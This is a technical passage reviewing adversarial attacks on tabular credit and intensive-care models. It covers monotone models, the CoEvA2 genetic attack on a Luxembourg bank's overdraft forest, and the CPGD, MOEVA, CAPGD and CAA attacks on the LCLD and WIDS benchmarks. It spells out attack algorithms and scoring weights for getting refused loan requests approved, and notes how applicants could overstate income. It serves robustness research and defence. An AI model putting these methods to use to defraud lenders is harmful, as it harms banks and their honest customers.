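Relations between features can make *c* impossible. If the model refuses *c*, no attack in the box works, because the possible rows are only some of the rows in the box. If the model approves *c*, a successful attack may still not exist, since the possible rows may all have a risk high enough to be refused. Evaluating *c* can therefore fail to certify a robust decision, but it never certifies a decision that isn't robust.

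To illustrate with an invented model, suppose a lender uses three features: the number of missed payments *m*, the credit-card balance *b* and savings *a*, both in thousands of dollars. The risk score is

*s* = 32 + 10*m* + 2*b* − *a*

and the lender refuses anyone who scores 50 or more. Ana has one missed payment, owes $8,000 and has $4,000 in savings. She scores 54 and is refused. Ben has the same balance and savings but two missed payments, so he scores 64. Each can move the balance and the savings by up to $3,000 in either direction, and neither can remove a missed payment.

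| Row | *m* | *b* | *a* | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, original | 1 | 8 | 4 | 54 | Refuse |
| Ana misses another payment | 2 | 8 | 4 | 64 | Refuse |
| Ana, best corner | 1 | 5 | 7 | 45 | Approve |
| Ana pays $3,000 off the card from savings | 1 | 5 | 1 | 51 | Refuse |
| Ben, original | 2 | 8 | 4 | 64 | Refuse |
| Ben, best corner | 2 | 5 | 7 | 55 | Refuse |

One evaluation settles Ben's case. Ana's best corner gets an approval, but it would make her $6,000 richer. If she has no other money, every dollar she pays off the card must come from her savings, and the best she can honestly do is 51. Her refusal is robust too, but to prove it the lender would have to search the possible rows instead of checking only the corner.

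This example is linear so that the reader can check the arithmetic. The proof relies only on monotonicity, so it also holds for any monotone model, such as a neural network or a thousand decision trees constrained to be monotone. Categories such as loan purpose have no natural order, but a lender can evaluate the best corner once for each purpose and take the lowest score.

The benchmark's budget is a straight-line distance of 0.5, so the permitted changes lie in a ball rather than a box. The smallest box that contains them all lets each feature move by 0.5. If 28 of LCLD's 47 columns are mutable, the best corner of that box can be as far as 0.5 × √28, or about 2.6, from the original row, which is more than five times the budget. The corner would still give a safe bound, but probably one too loose to certify many loans. The method is much more useful when a lender sets a separate limit for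 each feature, such as "$3,000 off the card balance".

### What monotonicity doesn't prevent

A monotone model doesn't stop an applicant from overstating her income, because a sensible model has to treat a higher income as a sign of lower risk. If Ana can declare her savings without proof, she can claim $9,000 and lower her score to 49. Monotonicity even makes this kind of lie easier to plan, because the applicant can be sure that a higher figure won't hurt, which she might not know with an erratic model. To guard against this, the lender can check the figure against payslips or bank records.

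Monotonicity also doesn't limit how sharply the score changes. The score from a model built from decision trees changes in jumps, so an applicant close to a jump may need to alter her balance by only a few dollars to get a better score.

Hall (2019) shows that a monotone model can still have security problems. In a public notebook, he trained a monotone XGBoost model on 2005 records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, then searched for adversarial examples and tested the model on random inputs. The problems he reports include too much emphasis on the most important features and unreliable interactions between features. The customer's most recent repayment status had an especially large influence on the score.

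His method of choosing directions also calls for caution. He gave each of the 23 features a direction according to the sign of its correlation with default, even when the correlation was close to zero. The size of the latest bill had a correlation of −0.02, so the model can never rate a customer as riskier for running up a larger bill if the other fields stay the same. The correlation is probably negative because customers with large bills tend to have high credit limits, which banks give to people they trust. The proofs hold for whatever directions the lender chooses, so if a direction is badly chosen, they guarantee that the model will follow it anyway.

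### The accuracy cost in credit models

Lenders adopt monotone models mostly because they are easier to justify to regulators and refused applicants. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) compared monotone and unrestricted models on five public datasets to measure how much accuracy lenders give up. He used three gradient-boosting programs, which enforce a direction while they build their decision trees. XGBoost and LightGBM, for instance, reject any split that would give the riskier side a lower score, and they limit later splits to keep that order intact.

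For each dataset and program, Koklev trained a monotone and an unrestricted model using the same records, features and range of settings. He chose the directions based on economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data, and left a feature unrestricted when the evidence was mixed. He defines the "price of monotonicity" as the percentage of the unrestricted model's AUC that the monotone model loses. He also trained XGBoost models with every direction reversed.

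| Dataset | Training records | Features with a direction | AUC lost | AUC lost with directions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | about 4% |

The fourth column averages the three programs. The German figures are too uncertain to distinguish from zero because the test set has only 300 records.

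On Lending Club data, requiring monotonicity barely reduced AUC. A 0.1% loss from an AUC of 0.72 is less than 0.001, while reversing the directions would lower the AUC to about 0.65. Koklev trained on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018, which is closer to real use than LCLD's random split. But his version of the data has only eight features, and he restricted three of them. The proofs require a direction for every feature the attacker can move, and LCLD has many more. Restricting all of them could reduce AUC further.

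On the Polish data, where the model had many restrictions and few records, AUC fell by only 2.4%, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on how well a model picks out the rare bankruptcies, fell by 14% to 16%. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, got 13% worse. A lender who looked only at AUC would miss most of this decline. Koklev suggests that the number of restricted features relative to the amount of data may matter more than the amount of data alone.

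He didn't attack any of the models, so the study measures the drawbacks of monotonicity but not its effect on robustness. Still, it suggests adding a monotone version of XGBoost to the LCLD benchmark, which lacks one. A lender could then check the robustness of each refusal by evaluating the model once, with every feature the applicant can change set to its most favorable allowed value.

Neural networks can also be monotone. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022) adapts to credit scoring a design that gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results. Each feature's contribution to the score is a single curve, so anyone can plot it and check whether it ever moves in the wrong direction. In an ordinary network, the effect of one feature depends on all the others, so no single plot can show whether that effect is monotone.

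### Testing for direction after training

If a lender's model doesn't have direction rules built in, the lender can still test whether it follows them. Metamorphic testing checks how a program's output changes between two related inputs, which is useful when nobody knows the right output for either. For example, a tester who doesn't know whether an applicant would have repaid can still copy the applicant's record, add one missed payment, score both versions and check that the added missed payment doesn't improve the score.

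*Metamorphic Testing and exploration for Machine Learning credit score models* (2025) applied this method to neural networks, random forests and boosted trees, using relations that reflect what a lender would expect. All three often broke the relations, random forests most of all. Neural networks broke relatively few on average but tended to be less robust. The usual accuracy measures did not reveal the violations, so a lender who picks the model with the best AUC may pick one that sometimes gives applicants a better score for missing payments.

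Koklev's plots show such a violation. In the unrestricted model for the Taiwan data, predicted risk dips at some points as the payment delay gets longer. The monotone version removes these dips.

Monotonicity violations matter most for security on features that can only move one way. Suppose one more credit enquiry would lower some refused applicants' predicted risk enough to get them approved. Applicants can't delete enquiries, but they can add one by applying to another lender, so anyone could carry out this attack by accident. A monotone model, in which more enquiries never lower the predicted risk, would prevent it.

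A test covers only the records the tester tries, so passing it doesn't prove that a model is monotone. A failed test can mean that the tester's expectation was wrong. Koklev advises lenders to leave age unrestricted because its relation to default is often U-shaped, with higher risk among the youngest and oldest borrowers. A tester who expected risk to fall steadily with age would report violations in a good model.

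### Why intensive care is different

Lenders can reasonably assume that many features move risk in only one direction, but in intensive care a very low reading is often as alarming as a very high one. APACHE II, a severity score that doctors designed by hand, gives points for both abnormally low and abnormally high measurements on the first day in intensive care. Knaus and colleagues published it in 1985, and more points mean a higher risk of death.

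| Measurement | 4 points | 0 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 39 or below | 70 to 109 | 180 or above |
| Temperature (°C) | 29.9 or below | 36.0 to 38.4 | 41.0 or above |
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 49 or below | 70 to 109 | 160 or above |

The later APACHE III score also gives points for both low and high glucose readings. Forcing a direction on such features would be dangerous. If predicted risk could only rise with heart rate, the model would have to rate a patient at 35 beats per minute as no more likely to die than the same patient at 80.

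Some clinical features do affect risk in one direction. APACHE II gives no points for age up to 44, then more as age increases, up to 6 points from 75. It also adds one point for each point below the maximum of 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. Age is therefore a good candidate for a monotone rule in a mortality model, though a poor one in a credit model.

WIDS splits a measurement into its lowest and highest value of the day, but risk can still rise in both directions. A lowest heart rate of 35 is a bad sign, and so is a lowest heart rate of 130, because it means the patient's heart raced all day.

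One-way features are also rarer in hospital data. The usual threat is a faulty sensor or a typing error, which can push a reading either way, so the proof about an attacker who can only raise the risk seldom applies. The best-corner method is easier to adapt. A hospital could replace heart rate with two features, beats per minute above 109 and beats per minute below 70, and require the risk to rise with both. The lowest risk within a range of possible readings is then at the value closest to normal. If the monitor shows 150 and could be wrong by 30 either way, the hospital only needs to evaluate the model at 120. This works only if the same range is safe for every patient, which is doubtful for blood pressure because a normal reading may be too low for somebody whose pressure has been high for years.

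## A test on a bank's working overdraft system

Researchers trained the LCLD models for experiments, and no lender relies on them. The year before the Luxembourg group published its first LCLD results, it attacked a model that a bank was using. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, tested the system that BGL BNP Paribas, a major bank in Luxembourg, uses to decide whether customers may overdraw their accounts. The bank had a practical reason to take part, as it said some malicious users were trying to game its validation systems (Ghamizi, 2022, *Multi-objective Robust Machine Learning For Critical Systems With Scarce Data*).

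### How the bank handles a request

When a customer makes a payment larger than the account balance, the bank's payment software sends the request to a random forest. The forest averages the outputs of 500 decision trees, each up to eight levels deep, to get the probability that the bank should refuse. It uses 46 features from about a dozen sources, and many of these features summarize the customer's history. The forest had handled more than 400,000 requests in 30 months.

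If the forest approves a request, the payment goes through without human review, and the bank later checks whether the customer repaid on time. If the forest refuses, an employee reviews the request and may overrule the refusal. The bank chose this arrangement to save staff time, but an attack that turns a refusal into an approval also bypasses the employee's review. The bank then learns of the mistake when the customer fails to repay.

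The bank also labels the requests it refused, estimating from each customer's later transactions whether they would have repaid. LCLD contains no refused applications. The bank's labels are partly guesswork, since nobody knows what a refused customer would have done with the money, but they let the researchers start each attack from a request the model had refused, as a real attacker would.

The bank trained the forest on 275,000 requests and kept 125,000 for testing. Its accuracy was 0.80 and its AUC 0.88 on the test requests. Both were 0.99 on the training requests, so the forest had memorised much of its training data.

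### Existing attacks produced no valid records

The bank's features and rules are confidential, so Ghamizi and colleagues give invented examples of similar complexity: a debt ratio must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income, and a risk grade must be a whole number from 1 to 10. The altered request must also remain an overdraft, so the payment must exceed the balance. The attacker can change 16 of the 46 features. The other 30 are immutable, including totals over past transactions and features that the bank controls.

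Ghamizi and colleagues first tried three existing attacks on every test request that the forest classified correctly. One, which Papernot and colleagues designed for a single decision tree, moves through the tree and changes features until the tree's decision flips. Ghamizi and colleagues repeated it tree by tree until the whole forest's decision flipped. The other two attacks, PGD and CW2, use gradients, which a forest doesn't have, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the forest and attacked the network, assuming that any input that fooled it would also fool the forest.

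| Attack | Decision reversed | Decision reversed by a valid record | Average distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree attack | 74.86% | 0% | 10.64 |
| PGD | 17.30% | 0% | 0.10 |
| CW2 | 80.00% | 0% | 0.37 |

The distances suggest that the attacks failed in two ways. The paper defines its features on a 0-to-1 scale, so two rows of 46 features can be at most √46, or about 6.8, apart. If the reported distances use the same scale, the decision-tree attack pushed features far outside their permitted ranges. PGD and CW2 stayed close to the original but still produced nothing valid, because even a tiny change to one side of an equation breaks it.

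The researchers modified the decision-tree attack to account for the rules by leaving immutable features unchanged, respecting bounds and updating features that depend on others, but this hardly helped. Starting from 4,000 refused requests, the modified attack reversed the decision for 25.85% and produced a valid record for 0.20%, but it never did both at once. The researchers also tried an attack by Kantchelian and colleagues that turns the forest into a logical formula, to which a tester can add constraints. On HELOC, a public credit dataset with half as many features and simpler rules, this attack found no valid adversarial example in 20 hours.

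Ghamizi describes the bank's systems as "prima facie robust" because their features and constraints are so complex, but an attack designed around those constraints succeeded. A bank that saw only the zeros in the table might have wrongly concluded that its system was safe.

### How CoEvA2 works

Ghamizi and colleagues call their own attack CoEvA2, for Constrained Evolutionary Adversarial Attack. It is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it by selection, mixing and random change:

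1. Take a request that the forest correctly refused.
2. Make 40 copies and fill their 16 mutable features with random values, within each feature's bounds and categories.
3. Score every copy.
4. Compare the copies in pairs and discard the worse of each pair.
5. Mix the features of surviving copies to produce new ones, until there are 40 again.
6. Change the new copies at random, giving each mutable feature a 1 in 16 chance of changing.
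7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for 10,000 generations, then return the copies that satisfy all the constraints.

The score in step 3 combines four objectives, and lower is better:

*score* = 2*p* + *d* + 100 × (1/*a*) + 1,000*v*

Here *p* is the forest's probability that the request should be refused, *d* is the distance from the original, *a* is the overdraft amount, and *v* is the average penalty for broken constraints. The researchers set the weights according to the bank's requirements and experience. The weight on *v* is so large that almost any violation outweighs success at fooling the forest. For example, take two copies with the same amount and distance. One is valid with *p* = 0.60, so *p* and *v* add 1.2 to its score. The other has *p* = 0.30 and an average penalty of 0.01, which add 0.6 + 10 = 10.6. The valid copy ranks higher because its score is lower, even though the forest would still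 classify it as a refusal. Invalid copies can remain in the search for a while, so it can pass through impossible records to reach possible ones.

The paper classes CoEvA2 as a grey-box attack. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the trees, but does need the feature list, the constraints, the customer's immutable values and the forest's probability for any record he chooses. A customer using a cash machine has almost none of this information.

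He also couldn't submit enough requests. Forty copies over 10,000 generations means 400,000 evaluations per starting request, about as many requests as the bank's system had handled in 30 months. The researchers managed this by running the attack offline on the bank's server, where each starting request took about nine minutes. Somebody with a copy of the model, such as a dishonest employee, could do the same. An outsider would have to build an imitation of the forest and hope that requests that fooled it also fooled the bank's model. The paper reports no such test of CoEvA2.

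### What the attack achieved

The researchers ran CoEvA2 on 4,000 of the 19,274 test requests that the forest had correctly refused. They counted an attack as successful only if the altered request was valid, got approved and asked for more than 1,000 currency units. They also ran the search with some objectives removed to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the share of starting requests for which each version found at least one successful attack.

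| Objectives in the score | Valid | Approved | Valid and approved | Valid, approved and over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints only | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |
| All except distance | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| All except amount | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |
| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |

Oddly, a search whose only goal was to satisfy the constraints never did so. Ghamizi and colleagues think that without a penalty on distance, the copies move too far from the real request, which was already valid. In that version, the distances ranged from 0.2 to more than 1,000.

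The full version succeeded for 8.45% of the refused requests it started from, or about one in twelve. That is 338 requests (341 elsewhere in the paper). The paper also emphasizes that the attack produced more than thirteen thousand valid adversarial examples, but these are mostly variations on the same 338 successes, since each search ends with 40 copies and 338 × 40 is 13,520.

In the successful attacks, the requested overdraft also rose within 200 generations to the highest amount the system accepts, apparently 100 million currency units, and stayed there. It's hard to believe that a bank would let a customer overdraw by that much without anybody noticing, whatever the forest's output. When the researchers removed the amount from the score, the search found valid, approved records for slightly more of the starting requests (18.79% against 17.2%), but all of them were for 1,000 units or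 less. Smaller overdrafts are a more plausible threat than the maximum, but these results don't show how often an attacker could get an amount such as 5,000 units.

The data and the model are real, and the bank checked many of the altered records, so the attack received more expert scrutiny than most attacks on tabular models. Outsiders can't repeat that check because they don't know which 16 features the attacker may change, and so can't judge whether or how easily a customer could change them.

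Treating past totals as immutable may also understate what a patient attacker can do. A customer can't change last month's transactions but can make a series of harmless payments this month to improve next month's totals. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2025) deals with this by changing the raw transactions and recalculating the totals from them.

### Retraining the forest

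Ghamizi and colleagues then took 4,000 of the valid adversarial examples, labelled them as requests to refuse and retrained the forest with them. They ran CoEvA2 again, starting from 4,000 refused requests they had not used before. It found no valid adversarial examples, whereas it would have succeeded on roughly 340 of the requests against the original forest. If the attack's true success rate had still been 0.1%, the chance of finding none would have been only about 2%.

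The result is convincing for this attack with these settings, but the retrained forest may have learned only a narrow rule. The successful attacks had converged on the maximum amount, so the new training examples probably also used amounts near it. The forest could block them all by refusing any request near the maximum. That would keep blocking CoEvA2, because its score rewards large amounts so heavily, but an attacker who requested less might still get through. The paper doesn't report rerunning the attack with a lower weight on the amount, which would have tested this.

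The paper doesn't report the retrained forest's accuracy on ordinary requests either. Retraining can make a model refuse more honest customers, and at this bank every extra refusal creates work for an employee. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* reports that its own method lowers performance on data without attacks by 4% to 7%.

While the retrained forest was still in testing, Ghamizi and colleagues proposed running it beside the original. If the original approves a request and the retrained forest refuses it, the request is likely to be an attack. In all other cases, the bank follows the original. This could close the gap left by reviewing only refusals, if someone reviews the disagreements. It is unclear how much work that would take, because the two forests will also disagree about some honest requests.

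Attackers can adapt, so one round of retraining is unlikely to be enough. SnT, the University of Luxembourg research centre that ran the project, said the long-term aim was a tool that would let the bank generate new attacks and retrain automatically. The bank's security policies slow this process because they forbid feeding live data to a model without manual checks, as Simonetto (2024) explains in *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*. In his simulations of the bank's retraining, he allowed 28 days for a finished model to reach production.

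### Later tests at the bank and on Lending Club data

Simonetto studied the bank's overdraft system again, using 1,093,587 labelled transactions, the five neural networks from the LCLD benchmark and the group's newer attack, which combines gradients with a search. The table gives the percentage of refused transactions that each network classified correctly, before and after adversarial training.

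| Network | Standard, no attack | Standard, attacked | Retrained, no attack | Retrained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 74.3 | 43.3 | 75.8 | 75.5 |
| STG | 73.4 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 77.4 |
| TabNet | 78.3 | 26.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| TabTransformer | 23.6 | 19.2 | 13.6 | 10.5 |
| VIME | 73.9 | 8.1 | 72.7 | 1.2 |

Retraining made RLN far more robust, while its Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures performance on both classes together, fell only from 0.418 to 0.415. STG was already fairly robust without it. After retraining, TabNet missed almost all refusals, and VIME did worse under attack than before. The forest's perfect score in 2020 is therefore weak evidence of how retraining would affect a different model at the same bank.

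Outsiders can use Lending Club data to inspect the kind of details that the bank keeps secret. The code for the 2020 paper includes a Lending Club example, although the paper reports no results for it. Simonetto's thesis lists nine relations for LCLD: the instalment formula, the limits on open accounts and bankruptcies, the two permitted loan terms and five ratios. It also reports attacks on an LCLD random forest of 125 trees with MOEVA, the search attack that followed CoEvA2. Retraining reduced MOEVA's success rate from 41.51% of the loans to 3.90%, a large improvement like that of the bank's forest, although the bank's rate fell to zero. For a neural network on the same task, retraining reduced the success rate only from 97.48% to 82%.

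## Attack experiments on LCLD and WIDS

CoEvA2 fooled the bank's overdraft forest, but the researchers had to tune the attack's weights for that bank, and the attack scored about 400,000 rows per request. The Luxembourg group has since built attacks that need only a table's list of constraints, without such tuning, and has run them on LCLD and WIDS. The first were CPGD and MOEVA, followed by CAPGD, which improves on CPGD, and CAA, which combines CAPGD with MOEVA. The details of each attack matter because a model can score well either because it is robust or because the attack failed to find inputs that would fool it.

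### CPGD: gradient steps with penalties

PGD, or projected gradient descent, is a standard white-box attack on image models. At each step, the attacker calculates how the model's error would respond to a tiny change in each feature and moves the row in the direction that raises the error fastest. If the row has left the perturbation budget, the attacker pulls it back to the edge. CPGD (constrained PGD) works the same way but subtracts the constraint penalties from the error. Leaving aside a repair step, which matters more in CAPGD, the rule is

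*L*(*x*) = *ℓ*(*h*(*x*), *y*) − Σ penalty(*x*, *ω*)

*x*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *P*(*x<sub>k</sub>* + *η<sub>k</sub>* ∇*L*(*x<sub>k</sub>*))

*ℓ* is the model's error on the correct class *y*, and the sum runs over all constraints *ω*. The gradient ∇*L* points in the direction that increases *L* fastest, *η<sub>k</sub>* is the size of step *k*, and *P* moves the row back within the budget.

The penalties make impossible rows less likely but don't rule them out. Suppose a borrower has 10 accounts, all open, and the model's error rises with the number of open accounts. Open accounts can't exceed total accounts, so each one beyond 10 adds 1 to the penalty. If each extra account also adds 1.4 to the error, *L* rises by 0.4, so CPGD keeps adding accounts that can't exist. If each adds only 0.6 to the error, *L* falls, and CPGD lowers the number of open accounts back toward 10.

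Equality rules are harder to satisfy. For a given rate, term and instalment, only one loan amount is valid, and an attack with a fixed step size will usually overshoot it in one direction and then the other.

Simonetto and colleagues tested CPGD in 2021 on a small neural network, using 4,000 LCLD loans and a budget of 0.2. CPGD found a valid row for 61.7% of the loans and a row that fooled the model for 22.0%, but a row that did both for only 9.85%. If the two outcomes were unrelated, they would coincide for about 13.6% of the loans, so achieving one seems to make the other harder. Increasing the number of steps from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the success rate only to 10.75%.

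Another attack ran ordinary PGD and passed the result to a mathematical solver, which looked for the nearest valid row. The solver found one for 2.4% of the loans, and the model classified all of those rows correctly.

### MOEVA: genetic search with three objectives

MOEVA (Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack) doesn't use gradients, so it works on decision trees as well as neural networks. It needs the model's score for any row it tries. Like CoEvA2, it is a genetic algorithm:

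1. Fill the population with copies of the original row.
2. Pick pairs of rows and swap blocks of features between them to make new rows.
3. Change some of the new rows' mutable features at random, within their bounds.
4. Measure three things for every row: the model's predicted probability of the critical class, the distance from the original, and the total constraint penalty.
5. Keep the rows that do best on these measures and return to step 2.

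CoEvA2 adds its objectives into one weighted score. MOEVA needs no weights because it compares rows on predicted risk, distance and penalty separately. One row "dominates" another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. For example, a row with a predicted risk of 0.55, a distance of 0.2 and no penalty dominates a row with a risk of 0.60, a distance of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.1. It doesn't dominate a row with a risk of 0.40, a distance of 0.3 and no penalty, because that row has a lower risk, even though it was changed more. MOEVA keeps the rows that no other row dominates, then fills the remaining places with rows chosen for variety.

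CoEvA2 starts by giving the mutable features random values, while MOEVA starts with exact copies of the original because the original already satisfies every constraint. Simonetto and colleagues found in early trials that starting with copies worked better than starting with random rows.

MOEVA succeeded for 97.48% of the loans on the network where CPGD succeeded for 9.85%. It had already reached 95.45% after 50 generations. Valid adversarial examples therefore existed for nearly every loan, but CPGD failed to find most of them.

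### CAPGD and CAA

Simonetto and colleagues suspected four causes for CPGD's failures: it shrank its steps on a fixed schedule, ignored whether the attack was making progress, didn't check the constraints between steps, and always started from the original row. CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD) addresses each of these:

1. Start from the original row, with a step size of twice the budget.
2. Take a gradient step on *L* and pull the result back into the budget. Call this row *z*.
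3. Add momentum by combining three quarters of the move to *z* with one quarter of the previous move, and pull the result back into the budget again.
4. Apply the repair operator, which recalculates features such as the instalment.
5. Remember the row if its *L* is the highest so far.
6. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if *L* has risen in fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint. Also halve it if the best *L* hasn't improved since then and the step size didn't change last time.
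7. After ten steps, do the same from a random row within the budget.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

*x*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *R*(*P*(*x<sub>k</sub>* + 0.75(*z* − *x<sub>k</sub>*) + 0.25(*x<sub>k</sub>* − *x*<sub>*k*−1</sub>)))

where *R* is the repair operator. With ten steps, the checkpoints come after steps 3 and 5 and then after every step, so the attack makes a few bold moves and then settles down. Because the repair comes last, it can push a row back outside the budget, and the attack must check the distance again at the end.

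CAA (Constrained Adaptive Attack) runs CAPGD first, then runs the slower MOEVA only on the records for which CAPGD found no successful attack. MOEVA runs for 100 generations of 100 new rows each, or about 10,000 rows per record, a fortieth of what CoEvA2 needed.

### Results at a budget of 0.5

The table gives the percentage of defaulting loans, or of patients who died, that each network classified correctly before and after each attack. The last two columns give running times in seconds.

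| Data and model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | MOEVA time | CAA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 124 | 83 |
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 50 | 10 |
| LCLD, VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 49 | 13 |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 60 | 57 |
| LCLD, TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 68 | 23 |
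| WIDS, TabTransformer | 75.5 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 65 | 49 |
| WIDS, RLN | 77.5 | 77.3 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 52 | 49 |
| WIDS, VIME | 72.3 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 59.4 | 50.3 | 48 | 41 |
| WIDS, STG | 77.6 | 77.5 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 64 | 59 |
| WIDS, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 77 | 25 |

On LCLD, CAA reduced the accuracy of four of the five networks to below 8%. It reversed TabTransformer's decision on about 89% of the defaulting loans that the network had flagged. The WIDS networks were more robust, except for TabNet. For example, CAA reversed only about 21% of RLN's correct predictions of death.

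One reason for the gap may be that default is much harder to predict than death in intensive care. The LCLD networks have an AUC of about 0.72, so many defaulters probably get scores close to those of borrowers who repay. Such loans lie near the cut-off, where a small change in score is enough to change the prediction. The WIDS networks are better at separating patients who died from those who survived, so more of those who died should score well above the cut-off.

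CPGD failed on LCLD, but it ran for only ten steps here, compared with 1,000 in 2021. Its schedule also divides the step size by ten after each step, starting at 0.05. If each move is as long as its nominal step, CPGD can travel at most 0.056 in total, about a ninth of the budget. Some of CAPGD's advantage therefore probably comes from CPGD using a schedule that doesn't suit so short a run.

Using only one type of attack would have overstated the robustness of some models. On LCLD, MOEVA left VIME at 24.1% but CAPGD reduced it to 2.6%, while CAPGD left TabTransformer at 27.1% and MOEVA reduced it to 10.7%.

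Simonetto and colleagues also tested BF*, an older attack that searches a graph of possible changes to a record. It beat CAA once, reducing STG's accuracy on LCLD to 53.0%, compared with 53.6% for CAA. It was also far slower. Against TabNet on WIDS, BF* took 10,472 seconds and left accuracy at 73.1%, while CAA took 25 seconds and left it at 5.3%.

CAPGD took between one and five seconds in all ten cases. CAA's time depends mostly on how many records CAPGD leaves for MOEVA. CAA took 10 seconds against RLN on LCLD, where CAPGD left almost no records, but 57 seconds against STG. These times are short enough that a lender or hospital could easily run such an attack every time it retrains a model.

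### What each part of CAPGD contributes

Simonetto and colleagues removed one part of CAPGD at a time and measured robust accuracy again. Higher robust accuracy after a removal means the attack got weaker.

| Version of CAPGD | LCLD, TabTransformer | LCLD, TabNet | WIDS, TabTransformer | WIDS, TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27.1 | 6.3 | 48.0 | 10.2 |
| No repair after each step | 38.3 | 30.4 | 48.2 | 10.1 |
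| No start from the original row | 38.0 | 33.1 | 54.7 | 20.7 |
| No random start | 38.0 | 10.8 | 53.3 | 17.5 |
| No adaptive step size | 44.4 | 7.3 | 64.9 | 42.3 |

The repair step mattered only on LCLD, where removing it raised VIME's robust accuracy from 2.6% to 17.9%. The penalty can bring an instalment close to its correct value, but the repair sets it exactly. On WIDS, the adaptive step size made the biggest difference.

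Attacks from the two starting points succeed on partly different examples. Against TabTransformer on LCLD, either starting point alone left 38.0%, and the two together left 27.1%. This suggests that more random starts would produce more successful attacks.

### Why the figures are upper bounds

Under CAA, robust accuracy sometimes rises as the attack budget grows. Under a perfect attack, it could only fall or stay the same, because a larger budget only adds to the attacker's options. For example, every row within a distance of 1 from the original is also within a distance of 5.

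| Model | LCLD, ε = 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | WIDS, ε = 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 23.8 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 61.9 | 45.9 | 22.6 | 2.6 |
| RLN | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 69.8 | 60.9 | 41.5 | 2.2 |
| VIME | 17.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 27.8 | 8.4 |
| STG | 59.5 | 53.6 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 70.3 | 63.8 | 50.2 | 7.8 |
| TabNet | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 29.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

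On LCLD, TabTransformer's robust accuracy rose from 2.2% to 7.1% when the budget grew from 1 to 5, and STG's rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. Any attack that succeeds within a distance of 1 is also allowed at a budget of 5, so STG's true robust accuracy at the larger budget can't be higher than 38.5%. At that budget, CAA therefore missed successful attacks on STG within a distance of 1 for at least a tenth of the defaulting loans.

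The gradient part of the attack is the most likely cause. CAPGD's first step is twice the budget, so its nominal length is 10 at ε = 5. Every LCLD feature runs from 0 to 1, so two rows with 47 columns can be at most about 6.9 apart. Even if CAPGD halves its step at every checkpoint, the step stays longer than 0.5 until the eighth of its ten iterations. Most iterations therefore jump across the permitted region when a small move would have been enough. A tester can avoid this by running the attack at several budgets and counting every success within the largest budget.

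A longer search doesn't always make an attack stronger either. Increasing MOEVA's generations from 100 to 1,000 raised TabTransformer's figure on LCLD from 7.9% to 10.5%. MOEVA returns only its final population, so it may find a successful row and later discard it. On WIDS, the longer search lowered all five figures, including RLN's from 60.9% to 56.7% and TabNet's from 5.3% to 0.9%. More CAPGD iterations also helped on WIDS, where using 100 instead of 10 lowered RLN's figure to 57.8%. The WIDS figures in the main results table are therefore still somewhat too high, even as measures of robustness to these particular attacks.

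Results on CTU-13, the network traffic data, show that a short search can make a model look far more robust than it is. RLN still classified 94.0% of the attacked records correctly after 100 generations, but only 24.1% after 200 and none after 1,000. VIME's accuracy fell from 40.8% to 0.2%.

### Is STG really robust?

STG kept 53.6% accuracy under attack on LCLD, where no other network kept more than 8%, and it also did best on WIDS. MOEVA and BF*, which don't use gradients, left it with 55.4% and 53.0% on LCLD, close to the 55.5% left by the gradient attack CAPGD. This suggests that STG's result isn't explained by its gates making the score change in a way that misleads gradient attacks, which would hide weaknesses without removing them. Longer searches hardly helped either, as CAA left between 53.5% and 53.7% whether its MOEVA search ran for 50 generations, 1,000, or any tested length in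 between.

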